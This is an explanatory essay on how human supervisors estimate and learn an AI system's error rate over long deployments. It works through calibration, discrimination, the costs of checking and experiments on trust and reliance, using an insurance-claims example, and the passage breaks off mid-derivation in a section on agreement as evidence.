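# Keeping human supervisors calibrated about how reliable an AI is over long deployments

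## What it means to be calibrated about an AI's reliability

A person is calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. If a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is calibrated at 70%. The same idea applies to a supervisor's estimate of how often an AI system goes wrong. Organisations give AI systems work such as reading scans, writing software and settling insurance claims, and a human usually stays responsible for the results. The AI would save no labour if that person redid everything, so they check some outputs and let the rest through, and their choice depends largely on what they believe about the AI's error rate. That belief can stay wrong for months before anything in the daily work corrects it.

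Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its workings, its outputs or the context of its use create risks. In the paper's hospital examples, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for a decline in the AI's performance. For the purposes of calibration, all of these people are supervisors because each is responsible for an AI's outputs and can check, correct or stop them.

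Suppose an insurer's AI agent settles 10,000 claims a month, and each settlement is an output. The ground truth for a claim is the correct settlement, established independently of the agent, for instance by an experienced adjuster who works through the file without seeing the agent's decision. The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong over a stated set of cases and a stated period. Here it is 2% of the month's claims, or 200 claims. The set and period should be stated because "2%" alone could describe last month's claims, the test cases from before launch, or only motor claims, and those rates can be very different. A check costs $6, and an error that gets through costs $400.

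### Confidence, belief, trust and reliance

People use "trust in AI" loosely for several things that can change independently. One is the AI's own calibration. Many systems can attach a probability to each answer, and a system is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often its answers are right. Another is the supervisor's calibration about the AI, which is how closely the supervisor's estimate of its error rate matches the true rate.

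Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the calibration of both language models and people on the same answers. Participants saw a question and a model's written explanation, but not the probability the model had assigned internally to its answer. Each participant then estimated, for 40 questions, the chance that the model was right. Their estimates were much further from the truth than the model's hidden probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly thought the models more accurate than they were, and longer explanations raised their confidence without making them any better at spotting wrong answers. The models are old now (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) and the participants were lay people in a single session, so the sizes of these gaps are little guide to a claims office in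 its sixth month. But with a model of any age, the model can be well calibrated while its supervisor is not, because the supervisor can't use a probability they never see. A supervisor can also be better calibrated than the AI. For example, an agent may report 99.9% confidence in every settlement while its supervisor, who has read the audits, correctly believes that 2% are wrong.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. It uses a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as time, workload and effort allow. Two supervisors can both believe that 2% of claims are wrong while one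 feels comfortable with the agent and the other can't stand it.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 11% found its results very trustworthy. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check at least some of the time. Respondents who thought the technology very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of high trust, compared with those who thought it useless. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a trust score reflects how much people value the tool as well as how often they think it fails. The survey can't show whether respondents were calibrated, because an answer like "sometimes" can't be compared with a numerical error rate such as 2%.

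Reliance is whether the supervisor accepts, checks or overrides an output. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) points out that an observer can record this behaviour directly, whereas an attitude such as trust has to be measured with a questionnaire. Software developers are the standard example of reliance without trust. The programming site Stack Overflow surveyed some 49,000 of them in mid-2025 and found that 84% used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents the rise in use and fall in trust as the survey's main result.

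*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be correct handed it more decisions. The effect was largest in a grammar task and much weaker in a visual one, where people delegated heavily anyway. General trust in automation also predicted delegation. Correcting a supervisor's belief about the AI's error rate should therefore change what they check, but how much depends on the task and on other influences, such as their general trust in automation.

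A supervisor can also rely on an AI successfully without judging its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and favour a demanding definition of appropriate reliance, which requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A supervisor who accepts all 10,000 settlements unread makes the right decision on 98% of them but does not meet that definition.

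Better beliefs about an AI's reliability don't guarantee better decisions either, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a person the right one. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated explanations whose wording matched the model's hidden probability ("I am not sure that..."), participants' estimates of its reliability improved, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants kept the model's answer in 82% of responses. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

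### The overall rate and the single claim

A supervisor who gives every claim a 2% chance of being wrong is perfectly calibrated if 2% of the month's claims turn out to be wrong. But these estimates don't help the supervisor decide which claims to check. If there are 10,000 claims and time to check 1,000, the supervisor will have to pick at random and will find about 20 of the 200 errors.

The supervisor lacks discrimination, the ability to tell when the AI is likely to be right and when it is likely to be wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point about AI systems in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*: a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

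Error rates by type of case are a useful middle level between the overall rate and the single claim. Suppose 1,000 of the month's claims are complex, with several parties or handwritten invoices, and the agent gets 11% of those wrong but only 1% of the other 9,000. That is 110 errors plus 90, the same total of 200 as before. The overall 2% rate is correct for the month, but it understates the error rate on complex claims and overstates it on the rest. Trust based only on that rate lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning that a person's trust follows the capabilities of particular functions rather than of the whole system. They also describe temporal specificity, meaning that trust follows changes in capability over time. A supervisor who knows the rates by type would use the 1,000 checks on the complex claims and find 110 errors.

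Calibration by type differs from discrimination, which is how well a supervisor ranks outputs by their chance of error. A supervisor who gives complex claims a 30% chance of error and routine ones 10% ranks them as well as one who gives them 11% and 1%, even though the first supervisor's numbers are badly off. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output received a higher stated chance of error than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Both supervisors score about 0.73, while one who gives every claim a 2% chance of error scores 0.5.

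For comparison, the hidden probabilities in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the people who read the explanations had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. Yona and colleagues put the usual range for AI confidence signals on realistic factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 is wrong on 25% of questions. If it withholds doubtful answers to cut that to 5%, it also discards 52% of its correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it still discards about 28% of its correct answers. A supervisor who checks only the claims the agent marks as doubtful should therefore expect many errors among the claims it marks as safe.

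Yona and colleagues conclude that researchers should prioritize measures of discrimination over calibration when they evaluate ways of reducing AI errors. That seems right for a score used to filter answers. A supervisor also needs the score to match how often the AI is right, because that rate determines whether checking is worth the money.

### Scoring stated probabilities

A calibration curve shows whether stated probabilities match events. It groups cases by the probability of error that the supervisor stated, then plots the share of each group that turned out wrong against that probability. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points above it mean that errors were more common than the supervisor said. The supervisor who says "2%" of everything produces a single point exactly on the diagonal, so a good calibration curve can contain very little information. The "30%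 and 10%" supervisor produces two points, at observed error rates of 11% and 1%, both well below the diagonal.

The Brier score condenses the record into one number, the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability that output $i$ is wrong, and $o_i$ is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. A perfect score is zero. Suppose a supervisor gives three claims error probabilities of 2%, 10% and 60%, and only the last turns out wrong. The squared gaps between probability and outcome are 0.0004, 0.01 and 0.16, with a mean of about 0.057. If the supervisor had given all three claims 2%, the squared gaps would have been 0.0004, 0.0004 and 0.9604, with a mean of about 0.320. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and weather forecasters have ways to split it into parts that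 show each.

When errors are rare, a small difference in the score can reflect a large practical difference. Over the whole month, a supervisor who gives every claim a 2% chance of error scores 0.0196. One who knows the separate error rates for the two types of claim scores only slightly better, at 0.0187, but would find 110 errors instead of 20 with the same 1,000 checks. The scores are close because most claims are right and both supervisors give most claims a low probability of error.

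### When a check pays for itself

Let $p$ be the probability that an output is wrong, $L$ the cost of an error that gets through and $c$ the cost of a check. Accepting the output unchecked costs $pL$ on average. Checking it costs $c$, provided that a check always finds the error and that putting it right is free. So checking pays when

$$pL > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

The insurer's threshold is 6/400, or 1.5%. The supervisor doesn't know $p$ and has to act on an estimate of it. A supervisor who believes it is 1% expects an unchecked claim to cost 4 dollars, less than the 6 for a check, and so lets every claim through unchecked. The true rate is 2%, so 200 errors get through and cost the insurer 80,000 dollars a month. Checking every claim would have cost 60,000. A supervisor who knows the error rate for each type of claim can do better than either by checking only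 the complex ones. Those checks cost 6,000 dollars and the 90 errors left among the routine claims cost 36,000, for a total of 42,000.

Under this rule, a mistaken belief costs nothing unless it crosses the threshold. A supervisor who estimates 5% acts the same as one who estimates 2%. Moving from an estimate of 1% to 2% crosses the threshold and is worth 20,000 dollars a month, but it only improves the Brier score from 0.0197 to 0.0196.

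The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that checks are perfect. If checks catch only 70% of errors, it rises to about 2.1%. Checking everything then costs 60,000 dollars plus 24,000 for the 60 errors it misses, which is more than not checking at all would cost.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a general form of the rule. In their model a worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and how much effort $s$ to put into verifying what comes back. The gain from verifying is

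$$\Phi(s) = (1-p_a)\big[(b_W+\ell_W)\,p_w - C_w\big]\phi(s) - C_v(s)$$

The AI's success rate is $p_a$ and its error rate is $1-p_a$. The stake $b_W+\ell_W$ is the worker's gain from success plus the loss from failure. A worker who redoes the task gets it right with probability $p_w$, at cost $C_w$. Checking with effort $s$ detects an error with probability $\phi(s)$ and costs $C_v(s)$. The insurer's rule is the special case in which detection is certain ($\phi(s)=1$), corrections are free and always right ($C_w=0$, $p_w=1$), the stake is 400, and the effort is set at 6.

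Huang and colleagues calculated these quantities for one clinician's diagnoses to show how an institution could do so from its own records. The implied chance of catching an AI error was about 9%, far below the perfect check in the insurer's rule. This figure is illustrative and shouldn't be applied to other settings, because it comes from 38 cases and success required agreeing with the experts on all 14 conditions.

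They then modeled workers who acted on a wrong belief about the AI's success rate, while the true rate of 65% determined the results. For every combination of skill at verifying and efficiency at manual work, they computed whether access to the AI raised or lowered the value of the worker's output to the employer. When workers believed the rate was 70%, more of them delegated when they shouldn't have, and access to the AI lowered the value of output for a wider range of workers. When they believed it was 60%, more of them did the task by hand, and both the gains and the losses shrank. These results come from chosen parameters, not observed workers, so only their direction should count for much.

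In the model, even workers who know the AI's success rate exactly can verify too little, because they weigh their effort against their own stake, which is smaller than the employer's. If the insurer's supervisor feels only half of the 400-dollar loss, checking is worthwhile to the supervisor only when the error rate is above 3%. A supervisor who correctly believes the rate is 2% will therefore check nothing.

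In the insurer's example, overestimating the error rate can cost just as much as underestimating it. If the true rate were 1% but the supervisor believed it was 2%, the supervisor would spend 60,000 dollars checking everything when letting everything through would cost 40,000. But a supervisor who checks too much sees the results and may notice that errors are rarer than expected, while one who lets everything through gets no such evidence.

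### Why ground truth is missing

Some of the evidence would come late anyway, because a claimant may appeal or sue months after the settlement. By then the insurer may have replaced the agent with a new version.

Establishing the truth earlier costs money. A quick look catches the obvious mistakes, but Huang and colleagues note that a deeper check means recomputing the result independently, comparing it with outside sources or consulting a specialist, and that each further step costs more than the one before.

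Sometimes a decision removes the evidence of whether it was right. If the agent rejects an honest claim as fraudulent and the claimant gives up, nothing later will expose the mistake. Similarly, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The known outcomes are therefore a biased sample of all outcomes.

Some work is also beyond the checker's skill. Gaube and colleagues treat error detection as depending on how detectable the errors are and whether the overseer can identify them. Yona and colleagues expect verification to get harder as AI outputs become more sophisticated. An adjuster who can't follow a surgeon's notes can read an entire medical claim, find nothing wrong and record it as correct.

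## How people learn an error rate when they see outcomes

Suppose the insurer pays to find the correct decision on some claims and gives the supervisor outcome feedback, meaning it tells them, case by case, whether the agent was right. Most experiments on how people learn a machine's reliability give this feedback immediately after every case, which makes learning much easier than it would be in a claims office. Even so, people's estimates lag behind the machine's actual reliability, and some people's estimates hardly change.

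### The ideal learner

The usual benchmark is the beta-binomial model. It treats the supervisor's opening belief as if it came from a number of earlier cases, $a$ of them wrong and $b$ right. Once $w$ real outputs have turned out wrong and $r$ right, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{a+w}{a+b+w+r}$$

The "beta" in the name is a distribution that spreads the belief over all possible error rates, and the fraction is its mean.

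Suppose a supervisor starts out believing that the agent gets 5% of claims wrong, but holds that belief only as firmly as if it rested on 20 cases ($a=1$, $b=19$). After the supervisor learns the outcomes of 100 claims, 2 of them wrong, the estimate becomes 3/120, or 2.5%. A colleague who holds the same 5% belief as firmly as if it rested on 400 cases gets to 22/500, or 4.4%, from the same evidence. Both have updated correctly. After 1,000 outcomes with 20 errors, their estimates are 2.1% and 2.9%. The evidence eventually outweighs the starting belief, but at 6 dollars a check, those 1,000 outcomes cost 6,000 dollars.

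Each outcome moves the ideal estimate less than the one before. If the opening belief counts as much as $n_0 = a+b$ observed cases, outcome number $t$ moves the estimate $1/(n_0+t)$ of the way toward what happened. For the first supervisor, that fraction is 1/21 for the first claim and 1/1,020 for the thousandth.

This is ideal only if the error rate never changes, because the formula gives a two-year-old outcome as much weight as yesterday's. Suppose the insurer installs a new version of the agent after those first 1,000 outcomes, and the new version gets 6% of claims wrong. After another 1,000 outcomes, the first supervisor will estimate the error rate at only 4%.

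### Classifying ships with an unreliable aid

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), participants classified vessels on a maritime display with help from an automated aid. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments that used this task. The participants were 260 undergraduates in Western Australia. The researchers excluded 20 of them who seemed not to be engaging with the reliability question, for instance because they gave the default answer more than half the time.

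Participants used a set of rules to classify each vessel as one of six types, then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. After seeing the correct answer, they used a slider to state the probability that the aid would get the next vessel right. The aid's reliability, meaning the share of its recommendations that were right, changed without warning in every condition but one.

| Experiment | Vessels per person | Reliability of the aid |
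|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40 vessels, then 75% |
| 2 | 160 | 75% throughout, or alternating between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels (one group started high, another low) |
| 3 | 160 | 90% for 40 vessels, then 30%, 50% or 70% for 40, then 90% again |

Participants in the third experiment knew at the start that the aid had been right 90% of the time. The others had no such figure.

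On average, people's estimates moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and did not fully converge on it. People also relied heavily on the latest outcome, so their estimates were much lower just after a failure than just after a success. This was unwarranted in these experiments because the researchers had fixed the number of failures in each small block of vessels, so a failure made a success slightly more likely on the next one. The same habit can help in a job where reliability does shift. Strickland and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that suddenly degrades an aid with a long good record. An operator who weighted all past outcomes equally would take far too long to notice the change.

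### A fast average and a slow one

The simplest rule that favours recent outcomes is the delta rule. After each case, the person moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards what just happened:

$$r_t = r_{t-1} + \alpha\,(x_t - r_{t-1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the believed reliability after case $t$, $x_t$ is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the fraction $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The believed reliability is a weighted average of all past outcomes in which each outcome counts $1-\alpha$ times as much as the one after it.

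These steps never shrink, unlike the ideal learner's. With a learning rate of 0.03, a person always takes the step an ideal learner would take after about 33 cases, however many cases the person has seen. That step is too small for a newcomer with a weak initial belief and too large for someone with long experience of a stable system. But it works well after a change. If the agent's error rate jumped from 2% to 6%, this learner's estimate would on average close about 95% of the gap within 100 outcomes.

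Strickland and colleagues fitted the delta rule, the beta-binomial model and five other learning models to each participant's series of estimates, along with a baseline in which the person never learns. They compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. A two-speed version of the delta rule did best in seven of the eight conditions. It came second in the eighth, where it would have come first if one participant with idiosyncratic answers had been excluded.

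In the two-speed version, a person keeps two running estimates, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high rate. The person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than some threshold, which suggests that conditions may have changed. A single learning rate couldn't reproduce the data because people reacted strongly to the latest outcome but kept a fairly steady view over the long run. A rate high enough to reproduce those reactions made the long-run view too unstable.

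For the group that began with a 95% reliable aid, the parameters averaged 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.30 for the threshold. Suppose both of a person's estimates are at 95% when the aid fails. The slow estimate drops to about 92% and the fast one to about 62%. The gap is 30.4 points, just above the threshold, so the person switches to the fast estimate and reports 62%. If the aid gets the next vessel right, the fast estimate rises to 75%, the gap shrinks to 17 points and the person goes back to reporting 92%. If the aid had failed again instead, the person would have reported 40%.

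Real participants varied a lot around these averages, and someone with a slightly higher threshold would have kept reporting 92% after the first failure. But the example suggests that right after a failure is a poor time to ask a supervisor how reliable the AI is.

The slow rate determines how long an outdated belief lasts. At a rate of 0.03, an old belief loses half its weight after 23 outcomes. The average slow rate across the eight conditions ranged from 0.01, which takes 69 outcomes, to 0.04, which takes 17. If a supervisor finds out the truth about only one case in 100, 23 outcomes take 2,300 cases. The insurer's agent handles that many in a week, but a system that handles 300 cases a month would need almost eight months. Applying the rate over such periods is an extrapolation, because participants got feedback every time, within moments, and these experiments can't show whether people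 learn as much from each outcome when days or weeks separate them.

When errors are rare, the estimate of anyone who learns this way swings above and below the true rate. Suppose the insurer's supervisor sees every outcome, learns only at the slow rate, and sees an error in exactly every 50th claim. The supervisor's estimate of the error rate will jump to about 3.8% after each error and fall to about 0.9% before the next. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 1.5%, so the supervisor will alternate between wanting to check everything and wanting to check nothing, although the true rate stays at 2%. These figures are also calculated rather than observed, because the vessel experiments did not test an aid that failed less than 5% of the time.

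### People who don't seem to learn

The two-speed rule describes groups better than it describes individuals. For 83% of participants, one model fitted clearly better than all the others. Among these participants, one of the two versions of the delta rule was the best fit for between 26% and 61%, depending on the condition. The beta-binomial model was the best fit for at most 9% in any condition.

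The never-learning baseline did surprisingly well. In the third experiment, it best described 4% of the classifiable participants when the aid's reliability fell to 30%, 26% when it fell to 50%, and 47% when it fell only to 70%. Strickland and colleagues point out that some of these people may not have been trying. The simplest model also has an advantage when there is little to learn, and participants who had just heard that the aid was 90% reliable had reason to stick to that figure. Still, even the smallest drop tripled the aid's error rate, from 10% to 30%, and lasted for a quarter of the session. A rise in the insurer's error rate from 2% to 4% would be far harder to notice.

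Some other participants followed a pattern known as "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". They kept an estimate until the evidence against it became strong, then started a new one from the point where the error rate seemed to have changed. A model of this pattern best described up to 37% of classifiable participants. Strickland and colleagues suggest that experienced operators may follow it more closely, since people who feel sure of an estimate have little reason to revise it. They also suspect that busy operators may stop learning for a while and rely on what they already believed. The experiments could not test either idea, because participants had a single task and saw at most 160 outcomes each. Both possibilities seem more worrying than a slow learning rate for deployments that last months.

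### Half the ideal rate

The supervisor of an AI agent that handles several kinds of work has to learn several error rates. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment in which 240 people worked with a simulated AI on three tasks. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. After each of the ten cases in a task, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next case right.

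How far each person should revise their opening belief depends on how firmly they held it. To measure this, the researchers asked before each task what the person would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. Someone who says 80% now, 82% after a correct answer and 72% after a wrong one is treating the opening belief as worth nine cases. An ideal learner with that starting point would move a tenth of the way toward the first outcome and a nineteenth of the way toward the tenth.

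Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as this benchmark required (0.52 of the ideal step in the main analysis, and 0.47 to 0.49 when the benchmark was set in other ways). The person in the example would report 76% after a failure instead of the benchmark's 72%. The benchmark came largely from participants' own predictions of how they would react.

This seems to contradict the vessel experiments, where people overreacted to the latest outcome. Part of the explanation is that ideal steps are large in the first ten cases and tiny after a hundred, so someone who always moves by the same fraction of the gap can react too little in a short experiment and too much in a long one. In the example, half of the ideal step is 5% of the gap at first and under 3% by the tenth case, not far from the slow learning rates of 1% to 4% that Strickland and colleagues estimated.

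Participants also carried beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task went with an opening belief 3 to 4 points higher in the following one, although the tasks had little in common and the AI's true accuracy on them was very different. Once the analysis accounted for the participant's belief at the end of the previous task, the AI's actual accuracy on that task did not help predict the next opening belief. Opening beliefs were also higher among people who were readier to trust automation, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point scale. An insurer that extends its agent from motor claims to medical ones should therefore expect the supervisor's opening belief about medical claims to depend partly on the belief they formed while supervising motor claims.

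"Half the ideal rate" is an average across changed and unchanged reports. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 reports and found that 67.3% were identical to the previous one, even though the participant had just seen whether the AI was right. When reports did change, the average step was about 95% of the ideal one. That figure overstates how well people updated, because it leaves out the times they should have changed their report and didn't. But it suggests that people more often make no adjustment than a series of small ones.

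Someone whose estimate slips from 80% to 78% may leave the slider where it was, so an unchanged report doesn't prove an unchanged belief. Biswas and colleagues say their data can't distinguish this from a real failure to learn. They could rule out the possibility that people stopped moving the slider because they were already right. Participants whose reports never changed in any of the 30 cases were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the start and end of a task, while the average error of the others fell from 30.5 to 21.1 points.

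People were more likely to change their report when an outcome was further from what they believed. With a highly reliable AI, almost every outcome is a success the supervisor already expected, so very few outcomes are likely to prompt a revision.

### Learning to read an AI's confidence

Outcome feedback can also teach people which outputs to doubt. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for an AI that misstates its own confidence. They showed 200 people a cloud of moving dots in two colours, along with an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and its confidence. Participants had to say whether the AI was right. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time, and participants found out after each of the 50 trials whether they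 had judged correctly.

One group had an AI whose confidence was about right on average, a second had an overconfident AI, and a third had an underconfident one. For a fourth group, the researchers reversed the confidence signal, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
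| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers modelled this learning with two quantities, a baseline trust $b$ and a sensitivity to confidence $w$. If the AI states confidence $c$, the person believes it is right with probability $v$, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

After each outcome, the person adjusts both quantities in proportion to the error in $v$, much as in the delta rule. In the overconfident group, $b$ fell on average from 0.62 to −1.9 while $w$ rose to nearly 3. With those values, a participant who at first took a stated confidence of 60% to mean a roughly 70% chance of being right would by the end take it to mean about a 33% chance. Baseline trust in the overconfident AI changed faster after its mistakes than after its successes, and the reverse was true for the underconfident AI.

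Many people did not learn to use the reversed signal. In that group, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. These participants stopped believing that high confidence was a good sign, but they ignored the confidence figure instead of reading it in reverse.

This is the most encouraging result in the recent literature, but it owes much to favorable conditions. An ideal observer would have scored 97% using the AI's confidence figures, which separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the confidence signals AI systems give on realistic questions. The AI also erred half the time, so each participant saw about 25 mistakes in nine minutes. At a 2% error rate, seeing 25 mistakes would take 1,250 known outcomes. If the insurer resolves one claim in 100, collecting that many would take more than a year.

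### Trust ratings can stay flat

The studies so far asked people for a probability. When people are asked about trust instead, their answers may not follow reliability at all. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, had 80 people judge whether images contained more orange or more blue, with advice from an automated assistant. The judgement was hard because the colours were split 51 to 49. Over 300 trials, the assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants saw the true answer after every trial, and every ten trials they rated how far they could trust the system.

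Trust didn't change with reliability in either group. The group that began with the perfect assistant trusted it more than the other group trusted theirs throughout, even at the end, when its advice was no better than chance and the other group's assistant had become perfect. Participants' own accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, which suggests that they kept following its advice whether it was good or bad.

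*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports an earlier version of the experiment without feedback. It measured reliance directly by counting how often people switched to the aid's answer after first choosing the other one. Trust was flat there too, but switching rose slightly in the group whose aid was improving and fell slightly in the group whose aid was getting worse. The difference between the groups was statistically clear, although neither trend was on its own.

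Participants may still have had a fair idea of how reliable the aid was, since the students in the vessel experiments tracked reliability when asked for a number. An organisation that wants to know whether its supervisors are calibrated should also ask them for a number.

People can come to rely less on an AI as they see it make more errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants first predicted whether an AI tool would succeed at generating diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it to earn money. Average bids were 27 cents among those who had seen one error, 24 cents after three errors, and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy tasks did not lower bids more than errors on hard tasks, although they might seem a worse sign. People can also give errors too much weight. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people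 often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless.

When an AI gets worse, people take time to adjust even if they can see the results. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess study in which the quality of the AI's advice dropped partway through. Players' performance fell sharply and had only partly recovered when the study ended ten trials later.

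### When the outcome isn't a mark on the AI

In all of these experiments, someone had already worked out whether the AI was right. At work, people more often see what happened next and have to judge the AI from that. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested 223 physicians in this position in two experiments (105 and 118). Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

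The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of label. Physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones, when the correct rating was 50 for both. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. Physicians gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47.

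The evidence against the labels was on the screen, but to find it physicians had to compare recovery rates between labels among treated patients, and then among untreated ones. Comparing all "high" patients with all "low" ones would have made the labels look right, because the physicians had followed the labels and treated more of the "high" patients. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, the average physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover and only about 14 of the 30 "low" ones. In both experiments, physicians who gave the drug to more of the "low" patients also rated it as more effective for those patients.

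Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no medical knowledge of it, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. These reasons could justify following the labels at the start, but they are a weaker justification for the effectiveness ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes.

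## What supervisors believe when outcomes are missing or selected

The physicians in that experiment at least saw whether each patient recovered. A claims supervisor usually hears nothing more about a claim after the agent settles it. The supervisor will still form a belief about the agent's error rate, mostly from whether its decisions look right and whether anyone complains.

### Agreement as a substitute for the truth

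When people can't find out whether an AI is right, they can still see whether it agrees with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three experiments on how people use this information. Workers on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk read about pairs of people who had met at real speed-dating events. For each pair, they predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again, saw a machine-learning model's prediction and then gave a final answer. They did not learn whether any single prediction was right.

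In the first experiment, 301 people began with 20 cases on which, according to a pilot study, most people confidently gave the same answer. That majority answer was right on 14 of the 20 cases. The researchers set the model's predictions by hand so that they matched the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, depending on the group. The model's accuracy was 70% in every group. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes. The model that agreed 40% of the time was right on those six cases but wrong on six that the majority got right.

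Participants then worked on ten cases that people found harder, where all three models made identical predictions. Those who had seen more agreement followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. The effect was modest: the 40% and 100% groups differed by a third to a half of a standard deviation, and no other difference between groups was statistically clear. People who had seen more agreement also thought the model more accurate, competent and reliable, although its accuracy was the same. So participants relied least on the 40% model, which would have been most useful to them because it was correct on the cases they got wrong.

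The second experiment, with 466 people, used agreement levels of 50% and 80%. After the first 20 cases, participants learned the model's overall accuracy on them, which was either 50% or 80%. Once they knew this, only the accuracy figure clearly affected how much they followed the model. Among those told it was 80% accurate, people who had agreed with it less seemed to follow it slightly more, though that difference could easily be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that someone who keeps disagreeing with a model and then learns it was right 80% of the time may start to doubt their own judgement.

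One stated accuracy figure was therefore enough to replace the impression left by agreement, so it matters which figure an organisation states. But a figure from 20 cases is weak evidence, because a model that gets 16 right could plausibly have a long-run accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%.

In the third experiment, 402 people again received no accuracy figure. The model matched the majority on 8 of 12 cases and contradicted it on 4, and the researchers varied whether people felt sure of their answers on most of the agreements and on the disagreements. They analyzed the 308 participants who had agreed with the model on at most eight cases, because agreement had otherwise differed between the groups. Being contradicted on a case they felt sure of made people rely on the model less, but only if they had also felt sure on the cases where it agreed with them. If they had been unsure on those cases,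 the contradictions had no clear effect. Lu and Yin worry that people who lack confidence in a task may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts them on something they do know.

The participants were lay people doing a low-stakes task for a few dollars. An experienced adjuster has better grounds for treating disagreement as a sign that the agent is wrong, but how much better depends on how accurate the adjuster is and whether the two tend to make the same mistakes.

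### When agreement is good evidence

Suppose that every claim is a simple choice between paying and refusing. The supervisor decides each one without seeing the agent's decision and is right with probability $h$, the agent is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

$$A = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

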